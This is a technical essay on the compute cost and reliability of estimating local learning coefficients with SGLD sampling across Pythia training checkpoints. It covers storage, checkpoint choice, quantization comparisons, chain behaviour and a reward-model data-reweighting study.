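Sampling and training both take about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so model size cancels out when comparing their compute. Dividing the total number of tokens used in sampling by the number of training tokens gives the sampling compute as a fraction of training compute. The Pythia models were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, so at the same sampler settings a curve takes the same fraction for Pythia-70M as for Pythia-6.9B.

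### From one estimate to 49,588

Pythia-1B has 154 released checkpoints, taken at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and at every 1,000th step up to 143,000. At each checkpoint, Ji and colleagues separately sampled the full model, each of its 16 layers, and each of its 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks). They did this for two versions of the bracket task, one with two types of bracket and one with four, for a total of 2 × 154 × (1 + 16 + 144) = 49,588 estimates.

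Each estimate used two chains, with 160 steps for a component, 180 for a layer and 210 for the full model. The totals below are calculated from these settings.

| What the estimates cover | Estimates | Tokens | FLOP | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, one checkpoint | 1 | 430,000 | 2.6×10¹⁵ | 0.0001% |
| Full model, all checkpoints | 154 | 66 million | 4.0×10¹⁷ | 0.02% |
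| Layers and components as well | 24,794 | 8.2 billion | 4.9×10¹⁹ | 2.7% |
| Second task variant as well | 49,588 | 16.5 billion | 9.9×10¹⁹ | 5.5% |

A whole-model curve is a negligible addition to a training run of this size, but the full sweep is not. At 10¹³ FLOP per second, the sweep would take one processor about 115 days. The estimates are independent, so 100 processors could finish in a little over a day. Ji and colleagues give neither the hardware nor the running time, so there is no published figure to compare this with.

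The sweep's share of GPU time can be much larger than its share of operations. The sweep ran in 32-bit arithmetic, while large models usually train mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, which can be ten times faster on the same GPU. If training runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and the sweep at 10¹³, training takes about 5,000 GPU-hours and the sweep about 2,750, more than half as long.

Restricting the sampler to a small component reduces compute by less than the component's small share of the parameters would imply. An attention head in Pythia-1B has 2.1 million parameters, about 0.2% of the total, but every step still needs the loss of the whole network. The layers below the component do not change during the chain, so a program can compute their output once for all 128 strings and store it, which takes about 134 MB. It can also skip the weight gradients of every other component.

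Together, these shortcuts would reduce the compute to about 60% for a component in the first layer and 10% for one in the last, averaging about 35%. The whole sweep would then take roughly 2% of training compute. Ji and colleagues describe restricting the sampler by masking its updates, which by itself saves no compute. They did store the lower layers' output for their separate curvature measurements.

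### Which factor dominates

The sweep's chains were very short. Ji and colleagues' smaller experiment, which used exact gradients, gives a rough idea of how much compute longer chains would need. Each estimate used four chains of 2,048 steps, with all 128 strings in every step. It processed 134 million tokens, about 410 times as many as the estimate for one component in the sweep.

The experiment made 630 such estimates on the real loss. Without the shortcuts above, these would require about 85 billion tokens, five times as many as the entire sweep of 49,588 estimates. Running the whole sweep with chains of this length would take 6.7 trillion tokens, 22 times as many as the training run. Even then, many chains would probably fail the convergence check, as many did in the experiment.

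| Factor | Low | High | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per component estimate | 330,000 | 134 million | 410 |
| Checkpoints | 1 | 154 | 154 |
| Parts of the network | full model | full model, layers and components | 124 |
| Training runs | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Task variants | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The five training runs are those Hoogland and colleagues used for their small language model, and the other figures come from Pythia-1B. Checkpoints and components multiply the compute by similar amounts, but sampling length varies the most. Doubling the number of sampling steps doubles every total in the first table.

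Five existing training runs need five times as much sampling as one. If the extra runs have to be trained first, training them takes far more compute than sampling them. Training Pythia-1B once more would take about 1.8×10²¹ FLOP, 18 times as much as the whole sweep.

### Other published campaigns

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient only for whole models. For models of a billion parameters or more, they ran four chains of 100 steps, with 32 strings of 2,048 tokens per minibatch. Each estimate therefore used 26 million tokens, 61 times as many as a whole-model estimate in the Pythia-1B sweep. At these settings, estimating the coefficient at all 154 checkpoints would take 1.3% of training compute.

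They used checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000, a range with 89 released checkpoints. At their reported 3.5 hours per estimate, covering all 89 for Pythia-6.9B would take 312 GPU-hours. Their other eight models together need slightly less compute per checkpoint than Pythia-6.9B alone, even though the smaller ones have twice as many steps. If all nine models ran equally efficiently, the complete set of curves would take about 600 GPU-hours.

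One estimate for Pythia-6.9B takes about 1.1×10¹⁸ FLOP, so finishing it in the reported 3.5 hours requires about 8.6×10¹³ FLOP per second, almost nine times the speed assumed above for Pythia-1B. Times calculated from operation counts can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, depending on the hardware and number format.

For very small models, estimating the local learning coefficient across checkpoints can take more compute than training. Hoogland and colleagues ran ten chains of 5,000 steps at each checkpoint of their 50,000-parameter regression model, for a total of 50,000 sampler steps per checkpoint. The stages they describe extend to training step 320,000. If a sampler step and a training step process equally many examples, sampling at seven checkpoints takes more compute than training up to that point. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*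 used chains of 4,000 steps on similar models, so even one chain at each of 100 checkpoints would take 400,000 steps.

The absolute amounts of compute are still small. Hoogland and colleagues' language model has 3 million parameters, and each chain ran for 200 steps, with 100 strings per step. Assuming strings of about 1,000 tokens, one chain takes 3.6×10¹⁴ FLOP, or 36 seconds at 10¹³ FLOP per second. A thousand such chains would take ten hours.

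Tracking components separately quickly raises the total, even at this scale. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used component-restricted estimates to distinguish the roles of attention heads. A similar check in *From Global to Local* took 15 minutes per head. At that rate, curves for 16 heads would take four hours, four times as long as training that model.

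Sampling takes a lot of compute relative to training for small models because they train on so little data. A chain needs a minimum number of steps to settle, and a shorter training run does not reduce that number.

### Storage and loading

For large models, storing the checkpoints is usually not the main cost of studying changes over training, although early proponents of this research expected it to be. They were right that storage would be cheap.

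At 2 bytes per parameter, 154 checkpoints take up 0.31 TB for Pythia-1B and 2.1 TB for Pythia-6.9B. The table compares the cost of storing them with the cost of sampling for one whole-model curve, assuming prices of $0.02 per gigabyte per month and $3 per GPU-hour.

| | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 0.31 TB | 2.1 TB |
| Storage price per month | $6 | $43 |
| Settings used for the curve | Ji and colleagues | Urdshals and colleagues |
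| Sampling time | 11 GPU-hours | 539 GPU-hours |
| Sampling price | $33 | $1,600 |

For Pythia-1B, whose chains are very short, the cost of storing the checkpoints exceeds the cost of sampling after about five months. For Pythia-6.9B, this takes more than three years. At the same prices, the component sweep on Pythia-1B would cost about $8,200, as much as storing its checkpoints for more than a century.

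The same proponents also said that researchers may have to train large models themselves or find a laboratory that will share its checkpoints. This obstacle has proved more lasting than the previous one, although a public suite like Pythia removes it for the checkpoints its developers chose to keep.

Storing weights in 16 bits is accurate enough for chains like those on Pythia-1B. Rounding a weight near 0.02 to the 16-bit format float16 changes it by at most 0.000008, while the noise in one step of the full-model chains moves it by about 0.002. A checkpoint used only for sampling can omit the optimizer's running averages, which are needed to restart training and can make the file several times larger.

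Loading checkpoints also adds little time. At 1 GB per second, reading a checkpoint takes 2 seconds for Pythia-1B and 14 seconds for Pythia-6.9B, while sampling takes minutes or hours. A sweep over components should load each checkpoint once and run all 161 estimates before loading the next. Reloading the model for every estimate would require reading about 100 TB, which would take 28 hours.

Storing all the sampled parameters would take about 74 TB over the whole run, since one draw from the full Pythia-1B model takes up 4 GB in 32-bit numbers and the two chains together retain 120 draws at each checkpoint. For two components, Ji and colleagues avoided storing the parameters by rebuilding selected draws from the random-number seed and the record of accepted moves. The rebuilt models' measured change in predictions matched the stored values to within 6×10⁻⁹. This worked because the sampler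 in that experiment proposes moves that do not depend on the gradient. Rebuilding an SGLD draw means running the chain again, because each step uses the gradient.

The losses along each chain are worth keeping, and those for all 49,588 estimates would fit in about 65 MB. They were available for 46,257 of the estimates but not for the final checkpoint on the four-bracket task, so Ji and colleagues could not check how much the burn-in steps had affected the result there.

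### Choosing the checkpoints

Measuring fewer checkpoints reduces the compute in proportion. For Pythia-1B, the measurements could keep roughly doubling the step number after step 512, using the checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000. Including the last checkpoint, this means measuring 20 checkpoints instead of 154, which saves 87% of the sampling.

This logarithmic spacing suits the start of training, when a model changes fastest. Ji and colleagues trained linear probes, simple readouts of the model's internal state, to predict the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. On the task with two bracket types, the probe in layer 2 explained 3% of the variance at the start, 56% at step 2,000 and 68% at the end. Most of the improvement came in the first 1.4% of training, which a checkpoint every 10,000 steps would skip.

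The same schedule leaves wide gaps later on, with no checkpoint between steps 64,000 and 128,000, almost half of the training run. Ji and colleagues switched off all eight attention heads in the first layer together and measured how much the model's preference for the correct bracket fell. In a series of six checkpoints, the effect was largest at step 32,000 and almost as large at 64,000. In a series covering nearly all the checkpoints, it peaked at step 15,000. The two series used different numbers of test strings, but the first had no checkpoint between steps 8,000 and 27,000, so it could not have shown a peak there.

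A sparse series can also miss a change that reverses. Switching off one head in layer 7 reduced the preference for the correct bracket by 0.28 at step 1,000, increased it by 0.14 at step 3,000 and reduced it by 0.11 at step 5,000. Someone who measured only the first and last of these checkpoints would conclude that the head gradually became less useful. These examples concern the effects of removing heads, but LLC estimates can reverse too. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, λ̂ falls slightly between two rises, and a gap between checkpoints that spanned the third stage and part of the fourth could hide that fall.

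A coarse pass followed by a fine one reduces this risk without measuring every checkpoint. Suppose a researcher measures 20 evenly spread checkpoints, finds three intervals where the curve bends, and then measures the seven released checkpoints inside each. That takes 41 estimates instead of 154, which for Pythia-6.9B cuts the total from 539 GPU-hours to 144. The second pass can locate a change more precisely, but it will not find one that begins and ends between two coarse checkpoints.

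This strategy also works only if someone saved the intermediate checkpoints, because recovering them later means repeating part of the training. Saving one every 100 steps would take 2.9 TB for Pythia-1B and 20 TB for Pythia-6.9B. Avoiding repeated training is a better reason to store checkpoints densely than the compute needed for any single curve, since nobody has to sample every saved checkpoint.

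Ji and colleagues used only 28 checkpoints for some compute-intensive curvature measurements. Across nearly all the checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature had a typical correlation of 0.55 with changes in the effect of removing it. Across the 28, the correlation was 0.44. The two analyses controlled for slightly different variables, so the wider spacing between checkpoints may not explain the whole difference.

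With a fixed compute budget, sampling fewer checkpoints allows more chains at each one. Running four chains at each of 39 checkpoints takes about as much compute as running one chain at each of 154. If the random errors are independent, averaging single-chain estimates from four neighbouring checkpoints gives about the same precision as running four chains at one checkpoint, and the individual estimates can still be examined for finer detail. But with only one chain per checkpoint, there is no other chain at that checkpoint to compare it with, and averaging does not help if every checkpoint uses the same random seed.

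### Measuring fewer components and datasets

Dropping components saves as much compute as dropping checkpoints but requires a way to choose the components. For their most detailed measurements, Ji and colleagues used 33 of the 144 components: 26 they had already linked to bracket matching and seven chosen at random. Repeating the sampling sweep on these alone would take about a fifth of the compute. However, choosing components this way requires prior knowledge of the mechanism, which someone searching for unexpected changes does not have.

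The choice of components can also change the conclusion. Ji and colleagues calculated what the LLC estimate would be at a high ratio of nβ to γ if the loss were exactly quadratic. They compared changes in this value with changes in the effect of removing each component. The typical correlation was 0.47 among the 118 components outside the bracket circuit but only 0.09 among the 26 inside it, so a study limited to the circuit would have found almost no relationship.

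Measuring each component separately can miss what a group does together. At step 32,000, removing the eight first-layer heads one at a time reduced the preference for the correct bracket by a total of 0.08, while removing all eight at once reduced it by 2.8. Searching every possible group would take too much compute, even for pairs alone. The 144 components form 10,296 pairs, and one short estimate for each pair at every checkpoint would take about 520 billion tokens, 1.7 times as many as training used.

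An alternative that takes less compute is to measure the 16 layers first and then only the components of the layers that change. This can miss opposite changes within one layer, such as one head becoming more constrained while another becomes less so.

A second dataset may need estimates at only a few checkpoints. Ji and colleagues repeated the component estimates on natural text containing brackets at 12 checkpoints, which took 1,728 estimates instead of 22,176. The ranking of components had a median correlation of 0.89 with the ranking on the artificial strings. This is good evidence that the rankings agree at those checkpoints, but so few checkpoints give little information about whether changes happen at the same time on both datasets.

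One could also record the loss on the second dataset while sampling on the first. Doing this only for the 60 retained draws of a 160-step chain, with minibatches of the same size for both datasets, adds about 12% to the compute instead of doubling it. The result is not an LLC estimate for the second dataset, though, because the chain follows the first dataset's loss.

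## Reliability at a billion parameters and above

A full curve for Pythia-6.9B takes about 539 GPU-hours, which is worthwhile only if the estimates are informative about the model. The largest models with known exact values are linear networks of roughly 100 million parameters, so exact values cannot show whether estimates for Pythia-6.9B are reliable. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that without known values it is hard to tell whether SGLD chains have converged, and that calibrating their settings can take a lot of compute.

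An estimate λ̂ can be reliable in value, ordering or timing. The value is right if λ̂ is close to λ. The ordering is right if the checkpoint or component with the higher λ also gets the higher λ̂, even when both estimates are far off. The timing is right if the curve of λ̂ over training bends when the model's structure changes. Timing is harder to get right than ordering, because it requires comparing neighbouring checkpoints, which differ much less than the start and end of training do.

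### Quantization as an outside check

Urdshals and colleagues (preprint October 2025; *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) compared λ̂ with how well Pythia checkpoints tolerate quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. This tolerance can be measured without a sampler. A checkpoint with a low λ has more nearby weight settings with similar loss, so it should tolerate coarser rounding.

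The predicted link follows from the volume law. Suppose that the allowed values are a distance h apart and the model has d weights. Rounding can then move the weights anywhere in a cell whose volume is proportional to h^d. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the cell should be no larger than the region with a loss rise below ε, whose volume is about ε^λ. The number of allowed values per weight grows like 1/h, so setting the two volumes equal and taking logarithms gives

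bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

At a fixed tolerance, the bits needed per weight grow in proportion to λ/d.

This argument compares volumes, but a cell with a small enough volume can still stick out of the region. The valley (u + v)² is an example. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula gives 6.6 bits per weight for the bowl u² + v² and 3.3 for the valley. But ordinary rounding can shift u and v in the same direction, so their sum can be off by as much as h. Keeping the loss within the tolerance requires h = 0.01, which takes about 6.6 bits per weight for the valley too. Rounding each weight separately cannot exploit the free diagonal direction, though a method that chose the two roundings together could. Urdshals and colleagues present the link as a less formal argument than their main theorem, which concerns an ideal code for transmitting a model together with its data.

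The experiment spaced the allowed weight values evenly around zero and moved any weight beyond a limit back to that limit. For each number of intervals, it used a search to find the limit that gave the lowest loss. It then recorded the smallest number of intervals that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5, a threshold chosen because the loss curves bend sharply near it. Other thresholds gave curves of similar shape. The checkpoints started at step 2,000 and stopped at step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable after that.

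In each model, the required number of intervals rose almost linearly with λ̂ over a range of checkpoints (R² ≥ 0.98). This is encouraging because the two measurements use entirely different methods and the largest model has 6.9 billion parameters.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the fit. The lines leave out some checkpoints, which appear as faint points in the plots. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, rather than for the number of intervals itself, although the two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

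Training time is a bigger problem. Both quantities rise during training, and two rising curves often fit a line well even when they are unrelated. For example, across nine checkpoints from step 10,000 to step 90,000, a linear fit between the logarithm and the square root of the step number has an R² of 0.97, or 0.99 without the first checkpoint. Urdshals and colleagues show that plotting the number of intervals against the training step gives similar curves, and they expect this because λ̂ rises with the step. The best evidence for more than a shared trend comes from a single checkpoint of the smallest model, Pythia-14M at step 90,000, where the estimate jumps and the quantization method fails.

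The slope is also far from the predicted one. For example, going from 20 intervals to 22 takes 0.14 more bits per weight. Under the formula, λ in Pythia-6.9B would have to rise by about 950 million to cause this at a tolerance of 0.5, but the estimates are only in the hundreds. Either λ̂ is far below λ, or the formula does not hold at so large a tolerance, and both may well be true.

Other ways of damaging the models gave more mixed results:

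| Method | Relation to λ̂ |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the limit chosen to minimize the loss | linear over a range of checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the limit set by the largest weight | same direction, worse linear fits |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of thinner ones | mostly as expected, but flat late in training for Pythia-6.9B |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | models with a higher λ̂ mostly tolerate less noise, as expected |
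| Equal noise on every weight | no simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads and retraining | curves too irregular to compare |

The result for equal noise is a concern for plain SGLD, which adds the same amount of noise to every parameter. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that the result reflects changes in weight size during training. Their own sampler was preconditioned, so its noise differed between parameters.

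Besides the gaps in the theory of SGLD, they report that Watanabe's β = 1/log n did not give stable sampling in their models. They also describe estimates in the hundreds as unrealistic for networks with millions to billions of parameters. In their conclusion, they name sensitivity to the settings and a likely difference between estimated and true values as the main limitations.

### How far the chains move in Pythia-1B

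Ji and colleagues asked whether the sampler stays near the checkpoint. They first defined a region in which the model still behaves like the checkpoint. Within this region, the loss changes by at most 0.1, accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points, and the predicted probabilities shift by at most 0.02 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. No weight matrix moves by more than half its typical weight size.

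They then ran chains on six parts of Pythia-1B (four attention heads, one feed-forward layer and the full model) at four checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000, which gave 24 conditions with two chains each. They used both the settings from their large sweep and the ones they attribute to the reference library, γ = 100 and nβ = n/log n. With 5,475 scored bracket positions, nβ is 636. All figures in the table except the chain count are medians.

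| Setting | ε | nβ | γ | Movement, in typical weight sizes | Chains ending inside the region | KL divergence from the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 5×10⁻⁶ to 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 1.77 | 0.012–0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 |
| Library | 10⁻⁵ | 636 | 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 |
| Library, higher nβ | 10⁻⁵ | 1,700 | 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 2.24 |
| Library, larger steps | 10⁻⁴ | 636 | 100 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 |
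| Both changes | 10⁻⁴ | 1,700 | 100 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.53 |
| Very strong pull | 10⁻⁷ | – | 10⁶ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 |

No chain stayed in the region at any ordinary setting. This result hardly depends on the exact limits, since even the smallest divergence at these settings, 1.56, is 78 times the allowed one.

The movement comes almost entirely from the injected noise. After s steps, the noise alone spreads each weight by about √(εs), which is 0.04 for 160 steps at ε = 10⁻⁵. The movement is the same at both values of nβ because raising nβ strengthens the gradient, but the gradient remains small next to the noise in each step.

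The gradient mattered little in the sweep, as a control experiment by Ji and colleagues shows. At the final checkpoint, the full model's loss on closing brackets was 1.38. The loss averaged 10.56 along the chain, and 11.59 when they removed the gradient and kept the same noise. Uniform guessing among Pythia's 50,304 tokens would give 10.83. Noise alone would therefore have produced an estimate only 11% higher than the actual one, so the estimate mostly reflects how badly a large random disturbance damages the network.

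### Why the estimates turned negative

Across the library's settings, the estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the median was −172 at nβ = 636 and −544 at nβ = 1,700. Dividing these medians by nβ shows that the chains' average loss was about 0.3 below the checkpoint's. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the chains for the full model and the feed-forward layer diverged.

The sampling chains had fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings. Pythia learned to continue ordinary text, and at 89% of the scored positions another opening bracket would also have been legal. The loss counts only closing brackets, so a model can lower it by no longer predicting opening ones. Predictions of opening brackets cause 77% of the checkpoint's errors. A checkpoint near a minimum of the loss on its training text can therefore be far from a minimum of the bracket loss.

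The negative estimates are therefore good evidence against using those settings on a narrow task, but weaker evidence against using them on ordinary text. Urdshals and colleagues obtained positive estimates when they sampled on the Pile, Pythia's training data. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem in their local measurements by replacing the task loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which is lowest at the checkpoint by construction.

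A stronger pull can keep the chains close to the checkpoint, but limiting each weight's spread to 5% of its typical size takes a γ of about 7×10⁵, which is 7,000 times the library's value. At nβ = 636, the loss then outweighs the pull only in directions with a curvature above 1,100. In practice, the draws are random noise of a fixed size around the checkpoint, which Ji and colleagues describe as the chain sampling only the prior.

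Raising nβ by the same factor of 7,000, to about 4.5 million, would restore the balance between the loss and the pull, but it would also bring back the difficulties of a high nβ. In the separate experiment with exact gradients, many chains failed to converge when nβ was 100,000 or more.

### Do the two studies really conflict?

The critical results could be questioned because they come from one model, one artificial task and chains of 160 steps without preconditioning. But the short chains don't explain the movement, since a longer chain would have moved further. With γ = 100, the pull eventually limits each weight's spread to 0.1, about two and a half times the 0.04 that the chain reached.

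Preconditioning might help more, since it did well on the larger linear networks with known coefficients. However, we can use the published estimates to check roughly how far the preconditioned chains went. At the nβ of 30 that Urdshals and colleagues used, an estimate of 100 means the sampled models' average loss was 3.3 above the checkpoint's, and an estimate of 300 means it was 10 above.

The limit of 0.1 that Ji and colleagues set on the change in loss would allow no estimate above 3 at this nβ, and even the quantization test's tolerance of 0.5 corresponds to an estimate of 15. The preconditioned chains must therefore have spent much of their time at weight settings where the model predicted text very badly. A γ of 300 would permit this, because it lets a weight spread by about 0.06 in a flat direction, more than twice a weight's typical size of roughly 0.024.

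A sampler that leaves the region is not necessarily faulty. In theory, the average rise in loss should be λ/(nβ), so if λ were 1,000, a perfect sampler at nβ = 636 would show a rise of 1.6, far outside the limit. But the volume law describes small rises, and its exponent may no longer apply once the model's predictions have collapsed.

In both studies, the draws behave very differently from the trained model. The studies disagree on how much one can still learn from such draws, and the answer differs for value, ordering and timing.

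### Value

None of the evidence supports treating λ̂ as the true coefficient of a billion-parameter model. In the Pythia-1B sweep, omitting the burn-in nearly doubled the typical component estimate, although this was measured at nβ = 1.77 and the factor may differ at other settings.

A low nβ also limits how large an estimate can get. At nβ = 30, a true λ of one million would require the average loss to rise by about 33,000, while uniform guessing has a loss of only 10.8. A damaged model can do worse than uniform guessing by being confidently wrong, but not by enough to produce a rise that large. At nβ = 30, badly damaged language models should give estimates roughly in the hundreds, more or less regardless of λ.

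Some direct evidence also suggests that a figure in the hundreds is too low. Curvature measurements by Ji and colleagues on the final checkpoint of Pythia-1B imply a count of roughly 2,000 for a typical attention head alone, and letting the rest of the network's weights vary too cannot lower λ.

If λ really were a million for Pythia-1B, keeping the average rise in loss at 0.1 would require an inverse temperature of ten million. By the earlier rule for minibatch noise, limiting the excess noise in the steepest directions to 10% would then take about ten million tokens per step, if each token counts as an independent example. A chain of 1,000 such steps would need 6×10¹⁹ FLOP, or 69 days at 10¹³ FLOP per second. This single chain at one checkpoint would use more than half the compute of the entire sweep of 49,588 estimates. Even 1,000 steps might be too few to sample the shallow directions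 well.

### Ordering

The case for ordering is better. Leaving out the burn-in hardly changed the ranking of components in the sweep, and Ji and colleagues found the same pattern with a Metropolis sampler whose chains passed the convergence checks. They changed its settings for 18 components on the bracket task:

| Change | Median change in the estimate | Rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|
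| Allowed spread of the weights halved | 0.25 times | 0.992 |
| Allowed spread doubled | 3.9 times | 0.975 |
| Inverse temperature halved | 0.51 times | 0.994 |
| Inverse temperature doubled | 1.95 times | 0.990 |

The estimated values here depend almost entirely on the settings, but the ranking of attention heads barely changes with them. A researcher can therefore get a repeatable answer about which heads the loss constrains most without knowing the right nβ.

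A repeatable ranking can still be wrong. Ji and colleagues also ranked all 144 components using two measures of movement. One allowed every weight the same absolute spread, and the other allowed a spread proportional to the typical weight in each matrix. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72 on brackets and only 0.56 on natural text. The true λ does not depend on the units used to measure the weights, so at least one of these rankings must differ from the ranking by λ.

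The choice also affects how strongly the estimates correlate with a component's importance to the task, which Ji and colleagues measured by switching the component off and recording the change in predictions. With equal absolute spreads, the correlation was 0.86 on brackets and 0.56 on natural text. With proportional spreads, it was 0.64 and 0.16. Among attention heads on natural text, the correlation with proportional spreads was −0.18. Importance is not the same as λ, so the higher correlations do not prove that equal spreads are correct. But because the correlation depends on the setting, it is risky to choose a setting after seeing which one agrees best with an expected result.

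The step sizes in the SGLD sweep also affect the ordering. They were 2.5×10⁻⁵ for attention heads and 1.5×10⁻⁵ for feed-forward layers, so the noise variance was two thirds larger for heads. Comparing two heads is therefore more reliable than comparing a head with a feed-forward layer.

For whole checkpoints, the quantization results support a coarse ordering within one model. Later checkpoints usually have higher estimates and need finer rounding. The results can't be used to compare different models, because step size and chain length both changed with model size.

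### Timing

The main reason to estimate the coefficient over training is to find out when changes happen, and findings about timing have the least support at this scale. A smooth rise like the one in the larger Pythia models has no bends to compare with other events, and it may have a simple cause.

If the noise damages every checkpoint so badly that the sampled loss always ends up near the same value C, the estimate is nβ·(C − L(w*)), which is the loss curve inverted and rescaled. Ji and colleagues found something close to this in their full-model sweep. Across the 154 checkpoints, the correlation between the estimate and the checkpoint's negative loss was 0.989 for strings with two bracket types and 0.991 for strings with four. The assumption of a constant sampled loss explained 86% and 92% of the variance in the estimates, respectively.

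Most of this agreement comes from early training, when the loss falls quickly. From step 2,000 onwards, the constant explained only 18% and 49%. So something besides the checkpoint's loss must also affect the later curve. It could be a change in structure, in the size of the weights or in how the chains behave.

The same effect could account for much of the rise that Urdshals and colleagues found. With nβ = 30 and a sampled loss near 10.8, a checkpoint with a loss of 3.5 would get an estimate of 219, and one with a loss of 2.5 would get 249, regardless of the number of parameters. This is only a possibility, because their sampler gave the gradient more weight than the sweep did. Plotting the average sampled loss next to the estimate at each checkpoint would test this explanation without extra compute, since every chain already records its losses.

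Estimates for single components are less tied to the model's overall loss. Ji and colleagues compared these estimates with their layer-2 probe for the distance to the most recent unmatched bracket. The median correlation over training was 0.75, and 0.60 after they removed the general trend over time. For the effect of switching components off, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.02, so the sampled estimates carried some information about when this feature formed.

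Weight size accounts for part of the relation. The same noise disrupts a matrix more when its weights are small, and the inverse of the weight size had a correlation of 0.51 with the probe after a similar adjustment. Controlling for weight size as well as time and the checkpoint's loss reduced the correlation for the estimates to 0.46 on strings with four bracket types and 0.24 on strings with two.

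When Ji and colleagues compared changes from one checkpoint to the next, the correlation fell to 0.05, or 0.06 without the burn-in. A user needs these changes to tell when the feature forms. None of the other quantities they compared, including two measures of Fisher information and the effect of switching components off, did much better. The probe's changes between checkpoints may be too noisy for any measurement to match. Small errors can also hide real changes, because subtracting two estimates keeps the random error of both and removes most of what they have in common.

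Averaging more chains would reduce that error but require much more compute. Suppose that λ̂ changes by 1% between two checkpoints and that each estimate has an independent random error of 3%. Measuring the change to within half a percentage point takes about 72 estimates at each checkpoint. For Pythia-6.9B, at 3.5 hours per estimate, this is about 500 GPU-hours for a single pair of checkpoints. Using the same random numbers at both checkpoints could greatly reduce the total if the errors mostly cancel.

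Checking how far the chains move takes far less compute. Running one setting on all 24 conditions in Pythia-1B requires processing about 8 million tokens, or around 80 minutes at 10¹³ FLOP per second. Recording each chain's distance from the checkpoint during an existing run adds almost no compute.

### Using the draws without estimating λ

The sampler may also be useful at this scale for purposes that do not need a correct λ. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used SGLD draws to correct a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that a language model can train on the scores. The reward model was built on Google's Gemma 2 9B and had learned to favour long and heavily formatted answers.

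They wanted to know how each training example affected this bias. Each example is a pair of answers to one prompt, one of which people preferred. For every pair they calculated a susceptibility, which predicts how the average loss on a benchmark would respond if that pair counted for more in training:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is the loss on the benchmark, ℓ is the loss on a single training pair, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the sampled parameter settings. If settings with an unusually low loss on a pair also tend to have a low loss on the benchmark, then giving that pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss, because it favours those settings.

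Wang and colleagues then specified the changes they wanted on three parts of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, and solved for the weight on each training pair that should produce them. The correct answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one in the Easy part and the plainer one in the Hard part. In the Normal part, both answers have the same style. The researchers aimed for a worse result on Easy and a better one on Hard. They retrained the model on the reweighted data with five random seeds.

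| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gain on Hard was 14.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. A more detailed target, with separate goals for five kinds of prompt, gave a smaller gain of 10.2 points on Hard. It raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered the score on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points. The weights also helped explain a side effect, a collapse in accuracy on safety prompts that the model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by ablation.

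This is a stricter test than a correlation between two curves, because the draws predicted the effect of an intervention and retraining confirmed the direction. But it does not test λ̂. An error in the loss at the checkpoint can shift an LLC estimate but does not affect a covariance. The covariance's overall scale also matters little, because a separate factor sets how strongly the weights change. The method needs the relative effects of different training pairs to be roughly right, and chains far too short or too wide for estimating λ might still provide that.

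The weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights describe the data and not only the model that produced them. This transfer makes a fluke less likely, but it also makes the success weaker evidence that the chains measured the particular surroundings of the 9-billion-parameter checkpoint. The control from Pythia-1B, with the same noise but no gradient, would show how much of the result depends on sampling from the intended distribution.

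Reusing the weights also saves compute, because the 27-billion-parameter model then needs no sampling. Each sampling step on the 9-billion-parameter model takes a third of the compute of a step on the larger one.

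## Alternative measurements and their cost

Several methods replace all or part of the SGLD estimate. Curvature measurements need no sampler, Metropolis chains correct the sampler's errors, and variance-based and multi-temperature estimators avoid subtracting the loss at the checkpoint. On Pythia-1B, the curvature and Metropolis measurements took more compute than the short SGLD chains, so whether they are worth using depends on the benefit of the extra compute.

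### The Fisher trace

The eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix F are the curvatures μᵢ in the quadratic formula for λ̂. For one attention head of Pythia-1B, with 2.1 million parameters, F would have 4.4 trillion entries. A program can avoid storing F by differentiating the gradient along a vector z, which gives the product Fz. This Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as two gradients, or 12 FLOP per parameter per token.

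Such products give the trace of F, which is the sum of all the curvatures:

1. Draw a vector z of independent standard normal numbers.
2. Compute Fz and then the number zᵀFz.
3. Repeat with new vectors and average the results.

The products zᵢzⱼ of different entries average to zero and the squares average to one, so only the diagonal entries of F remain, and they sum to the trace. When nβμᵢ is much smaller than γ in every direction, the quadratic formula reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the trace, so the trace contains the same information as the LLC estimate.

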